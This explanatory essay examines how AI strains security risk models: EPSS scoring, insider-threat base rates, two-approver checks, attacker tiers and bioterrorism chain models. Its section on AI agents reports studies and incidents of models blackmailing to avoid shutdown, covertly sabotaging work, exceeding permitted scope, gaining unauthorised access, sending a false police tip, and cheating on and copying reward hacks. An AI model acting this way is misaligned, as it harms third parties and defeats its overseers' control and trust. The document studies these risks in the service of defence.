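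EPSS scores can also be hard to interpret for flaws found with AI. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. One and three months after publication, the extra flaws these companies disclosed had about the same EPSS scores as flaws in the comparison groups, yet the study found no sign that attackers were using them. According to the study, early scores rest largely on features such as the type of weakness, so they partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks. Attackers also exploited only about 0.23 flaws per company per month, too few for the study to detect anything but a large change.

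If EPSS scores for AI-found flaws are distributed like those for other flaws, the share of flaws above any given score will stay the same as the total grows. A team that repairs everything above 10 per cent would have ten times as much work if the number of flaws rose tenfold.

### Anthropic's advice and its critics

In April 2026 Anthropic published a guide for security teams facing AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic advised them to expect about ten times as many vulnerability findings, patch the KEV list first, and then patch everything above an EPSS threshold of their choosing. According to an article published by O'Reilly, this was apparently the first time a leading AI company had endorsed a purpose-built predictive model for a defensive task.

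The makers of EPSS agreed, with a reservation. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* argues that EPSS describes attackers across the whole internet and has no information about a particular organisation, such as which machines an attacker can reach, which of them matter to the business, or what defences are in place. The argument is correct, though the company has an interest in making it because it sells models trained on such local data.

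It also becomes stronger as attacks get cheaper. EPSS estimates the chance that anyone, anywhere, will exploit a flaw. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program, sensors monitor all of them, and each has the same independent chance of being attacked in a given month. If that chance is one in 100,000, the probability of at least one attack is about 10 per cent. At one in 10,000 it is 63 per cent, and at one in 1,000 it is almost 100 per cent. The global forecast can therefore nearly reach its maximum while each organisation's risk is only 0.1 per cent. At that point, organisations would have to decide what to repair almost entirely from local facts.

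Ramy Houssaini of the internet company Cloudflare objected more strongly in CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026). He called both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated", arguing that EPSS relies on lagging data while AI has cut the time to exploit a flaw to minutes. He recommended real-time defense, which Cloudflare sells. His criticism fits the flaws that attackers use within a day, but EPSS can still be useful for the many flaws in VulnCheck's data that took months to show evidence of exploitation.

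The same article quotes Michael Roytman, one of the creators of EPSS and a co-founder of Empirical Security, who compares EPSS to a weather forecast that tells people when to carry an umbrella. Unlike the weather, attackers can react to the forecast, because EPSS scores are free and public. If most defenders followed the same threshold, attackers would know which flaws those defenders were leaving unpatched. An attacker who can make an exploit for any flaw could then work through them. None of the studies above tested for this, but one sign of it would be a shift in attacks towards low-scoring flaws.

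### Calibration and ranking

The dispute mixes two questions that can have different answers, whether EPSS's probabilities are right and whether its ranking is useful. If attackers doubled their activity against every flaw, the probabilities would all be too low, but EPSS would still rank the flaws correctly. If every flaw had a 50 per cent chance of exploitation, EPSS could be perfectly calibrated and its ranking would still be worthless, as with the 1,000 targets when an attack cost $100.

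A team that repairs a fixed number of flaws each month needs only the EPSS ranking, but one that repairs everything above a threshold, or multiplies the score by the cost of a break-in, also needs the probabilities to be well calibrated. In the past, attack patterns changed slowly enough for retraining to keep up. Empirical Security reported that EPSS version 3 lost accuracy only slightly in the two years after its release in 2023, but that was before AI could write browser exploits. The direction of any future error is hard to guess, because the falling share of flaws that attackers exploit would make old probabilities too high, while a surge in attacks would make them too low.

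A simple way to test calibration is to take all the flaws scored near 10 per cent on one day and count how many the sensors saw attackers use over the next 30 days. If the scores are calibrated, about 100 out of 1,000 such flaws should come under attack, and chance alone would rarely move the total outside the range from 80 to 120. A count of 150 would mean that the scores were too low, unless the extra attacks all came from one campaign against related flaws. Repeating the count over several months would guard against that. Martinuz and Ceravolo say that their comparison does not measure calibration. The announcement of version 5 reports better calibration but does not include such a count.

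Retraining can correct miscalibration once somebody notices it, but a ranking can also fail because flaws no longer differ in how likely they are to be attacked. Repeating Martinuz and Ceravolo's test on flaws published after EPSS version 5 came out in June 2026 would help show whether this has happened. If EPSS still identified about 40 per cent of later KEV entries with 5 per cent of the effort, its ranking would be as useful as it was in 2025. If it identified close to 5 per cent, it would be no better than guessing. Around 50 new KEV entries would be enough to distinguish a 40 per cent rate from a 20 per cent rate.

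Repair capacity also limits how much any model can help. If attackers came to exploit 30 per cent of all flaws, a team able to repair only 5 per cent of all flaws could fix at most a sixth of the exploited ones, even with a perfect ranking.

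## Insider-threat models: the assumption that insiders are rare and independent

CVSS and EPSS concern flaws that help an attacker get into a system. Insiders, including contractors and suppliers' technicians as well as employees, already have access, so they avoid most of the obstacles that deter outsiders. Organisations accept this risk because few people betray an employer, and because safeguards often force a malicious insider to find an accomplice. AI can weaken both protections. It can make it easier to place an insider, and employers are giving AI agents access that they used to reserve for staff.

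### From grievance to act

Shaw and Sellers analysed betrayal as a process that develops over time in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published by the CIA. Shaw describes the steps in *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*. Someone arrives with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric problem, an earlier violation or risky contacts. A stressor then raises the risk, the person's behaviour at work becomes worrying, and the employer often responds badly. For example, a bank clerk with gambling debts might lose a promotion, start arguing with colleagues, receive a clumsy reprimand and then sell customer records. Under this model, employers have several chances to step in before the crime.

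The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute studies actual insider cases. The institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012) draws on more than 700 of them and recommends 19 practices. The first edition, *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005), already advised employers to enforce separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task between people, and least privilege, which gives each person only the access the job needs.

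A collection of cases shows which troubles known insiders had in common, but not how many honest employees had them too. Suppose 60 per cent of traitors had a dispute with a manager beforehand, compared with 5 per cent of all staff. In a company of 10,000 people with one traitor, 500 people have had such a dispute, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the traitor is among them. Each of the 500 therefore has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being the traitor. That is 12 times the company average, but far too low to justify an accusation.

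Nobody knows the true number of traitors, because some are never caught. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) found the likelihood of malicious insider attacks hard to assess. The experts it consulted agreed that people underestimated the threat from insiders at outside suppliers.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an employer monitors 10,000 staff with a detector that catches 90 per cent of traitors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest people. The chance that an alarm is right is

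P = (h × b) / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of staff who are traitors (the base rate), h is the share of traitors the detector catches, and f is the share of honest staff it flags.

| Traitors among 10,000 staff | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 189 | 48% |

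With one traitor in 10,000 people, investigators would question about 100 innocent people for each traitor they found and would probably soon stop taking alarms seriously. With one in 100, nearly half the alarms would be correct. This detector therefore becomes more useful as traitors become more common, whereas the rise in attacks on the 1,000 targets made the likelihood term useless for ranking.

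The danger is that the employer doesn't notice the change. If the number of traitors rises from one to ten, the number of alarms rises only from 101 to 109, and chance could easily move it by that much from one year to the next. To notice, the employer would have to investigate the alarms and count the correct ones, but it has a reason not to, since most past alarms were false.

### Two people and one cause

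Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action, such as a large payment or a change to a critical system. Suppose that each approver wrongly accepts one bad request in 100. The chance that both accept it is

P(both fail) = p × q

where p is the chance that the first approver fails, and q is the chance that the second fails when the first has. If the two are independent, q is also 0.01 and the result is 0.0001. Out of 10,000 bad requests, one would get through.

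If q rises to 0.1, ten bad requests get through. If both approvers are copies of one AI model and fail for the same reason, q can approach 1 and the result approaches 0.01, which lets through about 100 bad requests. The second approval then adds cost and delay but almost no protection. Testing each approver separately would not reveal this, as with the two backup systems that ran the same program.

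Human approvers are not fully independent. They may have the same manager, the same training and the same desire to finish work quickly. But a traitor who wants a colleague's help has to ask for it, and the colleague may report the request. If one employee in 10,000 is a traitor, the chance that two people picked at random are both traitors is one in 100 million. The real risk is higher because a traitor will try to choose a sympathetic partner, but finding one takes time and risks exposure.

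### Outsiders who pass as staff

AI can help outsiders get an insider's access or pass for someone who has it. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. The scheme was older than the AI tools, but North Korea previously had to train each worker for years. Some of the workers Anthropic described could not write basic code or professional English without help.

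An impostor of this kind does not follow the critical path from grievance to act, because the intention comes before the job, so the warning signs that employers look for may never appear. Suppose a company hires 200 remote workers in a year and two are impostors. If the detector worked as well on them as on other insiders, 48 per cent of alarms about this group would be correct. If it caught only 30 per cent of impostors, 23 per cent would be correct. Both figures are far higher than 0.9 per cent, so a company should estimate a separate base rate for remote hires instead of using the company average.

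Impersonation can also defeat checks that seem independent. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described how a finance worker had paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The engineering company Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The worker had doubted the original message but stopped doubting it after seeing the colleagues, whose seemingly separate confirmations all came from one group of criminals.

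These cases show that the methods work, but not how common they are. Neither involved persuading a real employee to betray their employer, which may remain harder because the employee still risks prison.

### RAND's tiers of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND sorted attackers by resources into five tiers of "operational capacity" and matched each tier with a level of security intended to stop it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

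| Tier | Type of attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
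| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND based its tiers on what attackers could do with a given amount of money and time when it wrote. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's Zero Energy network costs $168, so a tier-1 budget would now pay for five, although a well-run company would be harder to attack. If a cheaper fake identity can get someone hired, a tier-2 attacker may also get the inside access that RAND placed in tier 3.

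Evidence from real attacks is more modest. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, and that this matters throughout an attack, not just in writing exploits. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. The NCSC saw extra speed in the autumn's attacks but no new abilities.

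AI therefore seems to be moving some attackers up within the lower tiers, mainly by replacing skilled labour. It is much less likely to move a criminal group into tier 4 or 5, where attackers can also rely on legal protection, spies and physical operations. A company that chose its defences for tier 2 in 2024 should check what an attacker can now do with $10,000, while one that already prepared for a major state has less to revise.

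### AI agents with staff access

An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as email or a company's code. If it has an employee's permissions, it can do the same damage as an insider without an outsider's help. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models in fictional companies and presented their behaviour as a form of insider threat. In one scenario, the model learned that the executive planning to shut it down was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers built the scenario to leave few other choices, so the figure does not estimate how often agents blackmail people at work.

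In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted largely of conversations without tools. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas, but its average rate of misconduct across three test scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training the model to advise users on their own dilemmas worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the data.

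These low scores can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models. An employer who used the blackmail score as the agent's base rate of misbehavior would be relying on the one situation its training had covered.

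Newer models have mostly stopped hiding their disobedience, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the clear exception. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a simulated AI laboratory where the model objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one. The other ten models never acted covertly in their combined 200 runs. Many of those ten did intervene without permission and then tell the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

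The scenario came from a deliberate search for failures, partly using Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, so the rates cannot be used to predict behaviour in ordinary work or to compare the models fairly. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. A clean record does not prove much either, because a model that sabotaged one run in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage.

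A rate such as 11 in 20 for a model differs from a base rate among people. If one employee in 10,000 is a traitor, hiring more people adds traitors slowly. If a particular situation leads a model to sabotage its work in half of all runs, about half the copies in that situation will do so, at every company that uses the model.

### What agents have done outside simulations

In 2026, AI models also affected real organisations, mostly during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise with an open internet connection, in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Its actions affected real people and organisations. As in the Zero Energy test, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards.

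Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. All four cases happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so they are a small example of correlated failures with a shared cause.

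After an earlier search had missed one of the cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The scan found the four known cases and no others as severe. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, compared with about one in five (nine in 43) in AISI's exercise. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anything real, and AISI's exercise was all about attacking. Neither figure is the likelihood for an agent that handles a company's invoices. Estimating that would require a count of the times such an agent had a comparable opportunity.

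Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later reported less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

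According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). No grievance came before the act, and nothing in the critical path would have identified this agent in advance.

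### Cheating that spreads

The two-person calculation depends on whether one agent's failure makes another's more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests that checked it contained a mistake, so a correct program would fail and an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions banned tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task that they could not complete.

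When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. If two agents each cheated independently at the 7 per cent rate, both would cheat about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the check accepted every cheat by the first agent and the second agent saw it, both would cheat about 6.6 per cent of the time (0.07 × 0.94), or 13 times as often.

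The correlation therefore came from what the agents read as well as from the model they shared. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three rounds, cheating stood at 12 per cent when honest agents gave warnings and 30 per cent when they did not. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the cheating did not always persist.

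An agent that reviewed other agents' work did much better than the worst case of the two-person calculation. Vaid had GPT-5.6 Luna check programs written by copies of itself, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Unlike the workers, the reviewer had no incentive to pass the test. This is good evidence that a second copy can be a useful check when the violation is visible in a short program, but weak evidence about flaws that neither copy can recognise. Rejecting the cheats also did not stop cheating from spreading, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheat in the record cheated too.

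Using a different model may help more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But switching models is not guaranteed to help. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An employer can measure q by planting violations and counting how often the second approver accepts those that the first has missed. If the first approver missed 200 and the second accepted two of them, the independence assumption would look reasonable. If the second accepted 150, the employer should treat the two approvals as little better than one. The result would hold only for violations like the planted ones, and the employer would need to repeat the count whenever it replaced either model. Some defenders go further and assume that an insider exists.

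## Biological threat models: multiplying the stages of an attack

The two-approver calculation multiplied two probabilities. Models of biological terrorism multiply many more, one for each stage of an attack, so that analysts can estimate the probability of an event with almost no history. The estimate depends on how hard each stage is and on whether the difficulties are independent, and AI could change both.

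### The chain

In its general form, the calculation is

expected harm a year = N × s × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × x

Here N is the number of people or groups who might attack, s is the share of them who try in a given year, and p₁ to pₖ are the chances of passing each of k stages. The harm from a successful attack is x, and the other factors make up the likelihood term.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each must pass five stages, each with a 0.3 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks a year is 10 × 0.3⁵, or 0.024, about one every 41 years. The table shows what happens if AI makes some of the stages easier and the number of attempts stays the same.

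| What AI eases | Chances of passing the five stages | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Two stages, which become twice as likely to succeed | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.097 |
| All five, which become twice as likely to succeed | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Four stages, which become certain | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3 | 3 |

Doubling two stages quadruples the total, to about one attack every ten years. Doubling all five multiplies it by 32. In the last row, the stage that AI does not make easier limits the total to three attacks a year, however good AI becomes at the others.

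That limit is reassuring only if the remaining stage is very hard, and even then the relative increase could be large. If that stage's chance of success were 0.01 instead of 0.3, successful attacks could never exceed 0.1 a year. But the total before AI would also have been much lower, about 0.0008 a year, so making the other four stages certain would still multiply it by more than 120.

Easier attacks may also tempt more people to try. If attempts rose from ten to 20, every figure in the last column would double.

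### One helper for every stage

As with the two approvers, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one applies to people who have already passed the earlier stages. Analysts rarely have such figures and are more likely to estimate each stage on its own.

Suppose an analyst finds that 30 per cent of would-be attackers could pass each of the five stages. Behind that average, a quarter of them have a capable AI model without safeguards and pass any stage 90 per cent of the time. The rest pass 10 per cent of the time. The average at every stage is still 30 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes all five is

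0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ = 0.148

An analyst who multiplies five probabilities of 0.3 gets 0.0024, or about 0.024 successes a year from ten attempts. Ten attempts would really produce about 1.5 successes a year, 61 times the analyst's figure.

The error arises because most people who pass the first stage have the AI model. Of everyone who passes it, 70 per cent also pass the second stage, not 30 per cent. The analyst would find this only by following the same people from stage to stage instead of testing new people at each one.

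Even before AI, a trained scientist was more likely than an amateur to succeed at several stages. However, experts usually specialise, and someone who is good at one stage may need a partner for another. An AI system that helps with every stage raises the chance of success at each one, so it can increase the overall probability of success by much more than its effect on any single stage suggests.

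### The Homeland Security assessment

The best-documented chain model is the one the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. A presidential directive had ordered a new assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on defence. DHS borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety, where analysts trace how a series of component failures could lead to an accident.

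*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, describes how the model divided an attack into 17 stages, from the decision to attack through its detection. Each stage had between two and 28 possible outcomes, and experts supplied a probability for each. A scenario was one complete path through the stages, and its probability was the product of the probabilities along the way. The model multiplied this probability by the expected deaths and used the results to rank 28 biological threats.

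According to DHS, a typical scenario might have a probability of around one in ten billion and cause tens of thousands of deaths. With 50,000 deaths, such a scenario would contribute 0.000005 expected deaths. The model added up as many as 193,000 scenarios for a single threat.

Five members of the review committee argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that multiplying one small probability by another understated the true consequences. They wrote that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, so the method would have made the risk look insignificant.

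Their argument is only partly right. Each path has a tiny probability because there are so many paths, but the model adds them all up. Dividing the choice of target into eight types instead of one splits the same probability into eight pieces, so the total stays the same. The sum can still be badly wrong if the probabilities of the attacker's choices are wrong, which was the committee's more serious complaint.

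The National Research Council objected that DHS treated attackers' decisions as chance events, like equipment failures. It thought the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". In the DHS model, the probability that terrorists would choose a threat would stay the same even if scientists discovered that it was far more harmful than they had believed.

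The council also objected that DHS had scaled the risks of the 28 threats to add up to one without publishing the number it divided by. It pointed out that a defence that cut the harm from every threat to a third would not change any of the published figures. The figures would also stay the same if AI made every attack ten times as likely, so anyone who relied on them could not detect saturation.

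The DHS report also miscalculated the expected number of repeated attacks. If an attacker who has just succeeded has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. The report's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement from the department's contractor gave 91. The council considered even the correct formula unrealistic, because the probabilities in the model would change after the first attack. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

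### An attacker who picks the best plan

Parnell, who chaired the committee, and two colleagues at the US Military Academy, Smith and Moxley, then compared the two approaches. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* reports their finding that treating an attacker's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the total. An invented example with three possible plans shows how.

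| Plan | Chance of working | Harm if it works | Expected harm if chosen | Experts' probability that the attacker chooses it | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| B | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| C | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Adding the last column gives a risk of 80 per attack. An attacker who wanted to do as much harm as possible would choose plan B, for an expected harm of 200. The chance-event method therefore understates the risk by a factor of 2.5 and gives the lowest priority to the plan that this attacker would use.

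If AI raises plan C's chance of working from 2 to 10 per cent, the plan's expected harm rises to 500, so the attacker switches to it. If the experts don't update their probabilities for which plan the attacker will choose, their estimate rises only from 80 to 200.

DHS (2008) disputed the committee's criticism in a technical response. It said that its experts came from the intelligence agencies and had already taken terrorists' aims and decisions into account when they gave their probabilities. One committee member had argued at a 2007 meeting that experts could do this. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the main one confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking.

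The department also doubted that terrorists could identify the most harmful plan. Its own models could not always predict the consequences of an attack, and terrorists had nothing comparable. In the example, an attacker who wrongly believed that plan A was best would cause an expected harm of 50, less than the 80 that the chance-event method gives.

DHS was right that experts can account for an attacker's intentions when they estimate a probability, and that assuming a perfectly informed attacker gives a worst case. But the experts' estimates go out of date when attackers respond to new defences and tools. DHS's argument also relied partly on attackers' ignorance. An AI system that helped attackers compare plans would make the worst case more realistic, even if it did not improve their practical skills.

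### What novices can do in a laboratory

A chain model needs estimates of uplift at particular stages. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best public experiment on practical skill, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for steps in producing a virus. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training and a list of goals but no instructions.

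A random half of the participants could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6 per cent), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, but with so few successes the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the lower rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

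Other results favoured AI slightly. On one core task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. After seeing the data, they chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made no difference.

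Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32 for the whole sequence, compared with the factor of about 2.9 that a modeller might get by applying the 1.42 to each of the three core tasks. The trial therefore provides little evidence that the benefit compounds from task to task. Perhaps the same capable people tended to succeed at everything, with or without AI. The estimate is too uncertain to settle whether the benefit compounds.

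The trial also left out several parts of a real attack. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project or hide from the police. Uplift at those stages could be larger or smaller than the trial measured, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The models dated from mid-2025, and participants did not always benefit much from them. Those who used AI more did no better on the only task with enough successes to test for a difference, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A newer model could give better answers, but some of what a novice needs may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

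Some studies instead measure the stages that involve reading and planning. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with a technical background did longer tasks that required programming. Such results give some evidence about the knowledge an attacker needs, but a chain model that used them for practical stages would probably exaggerate uplift. Hong and colleagues chose their models for their high scores on similar biology tests, but the models made little difference in the laboratory.

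### From uplift to an annual probability

Estimating the risk from uplift also requires estimates for the other stages of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups using six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share with the necessary skill, the share whom defences would stop, the share who would try in a year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the deaths if it did.

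Righetti compared a baseline with a scenario in which AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning. In that scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates with the necessary skill rises from about 1 to 11 per cent.

| | Baseline | With AI coaching and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
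| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,000 to 305,000) |

The number of people able to attack rises 11-fold but the probability only sevenfold, because the added people are less likely to try. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million graduates. AI raises the graduates' rate to 0.06, because more people would try an easier task, but this is still a fifth of the biologists' rate. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the model and gave similar estimates, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

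The upper end of each interval for the annual chance is at least 70 times the lower end, so the baseline chance could be higher than the chance in the AI scenario. Comparing the two estimates is more useful than relying on either alone, because a mistake about, for example, the chance that an attack spreads would affect both equally.

### Expert forecasts

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

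Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already closer to 1.5 per cent than to 0.3 per cent. The forecasts of AI progress were wrong within months, which is a reason to revisit any probability based on them.

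The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to get round their safety rules, and if governments required sellers of made-to-order genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts thus thought that these two kinds of safeguard could cancel most of the effect of a very large rise in skill, as one would expect when one or two stages of an attack are blocked.

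A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tested some of these judgements against a real result. It asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial before anyone had seen it. The median forecast was 12 per cent success with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI, but the actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were furthest out, at 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16.

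The same people put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, although AI had already met the condition under which the earlier group had said 1.5 per cent. The two groups only partly overlapped, and the definition this time also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, so the lower figure may not reflect a change of mind. A quarter of the later group gave 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell to 0.2 per cent.

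Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median risk estimate was 0.7 per cent, up from 0.3, so a fivefold increase in the success rate only about doubled the expected risk. A chain model would give the same answer if novices accounted for a third of the original risk, because multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 2.3 times the total. The rest could come from trained attackers and from laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted as human-caused. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but their answers are a reason not to apply novice uplift to the whole risk.

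### Why attacks have been rare

Biological attacks have been very rare. Some think that the need for practical skill and materials, along with a lack of interest, has kept them rare and will continue to do so. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for instance, criticised the DHS assessment for stressing severe scenarios while taking little account of what is known about adversaries' intent and capability. Others reply that there have been too few attacks to measure a rate. Balicer, in *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, lists intent and the frequency of different attacks among the inputs that a numerical assessment would need.

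Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports the sceptics, because more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks even with a free laboratory, free materials and eight weeks. But about one in 15 succeeded using only the internet. If that rate held for the real work, which is harder, a lack of skill alone would not explain why attacks are so rare. The main reason would have to be a shortage of materials or of people who want to attack.

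It matters a great deal which explanation is right, because very different risks can produce the same history. A world in which almost nobody tries, for instance, could have the same history as the earlier example.

| | Many try and most fail | Almost nobody tries |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 0.081 |
| Stages that stop attackers | Five, each with a 0.3 chance of success | One, with a 0.3 chance of success |
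| Successful attacks a year | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Successful attacks a year if AI made every stage certain | 10 | 0.081 |

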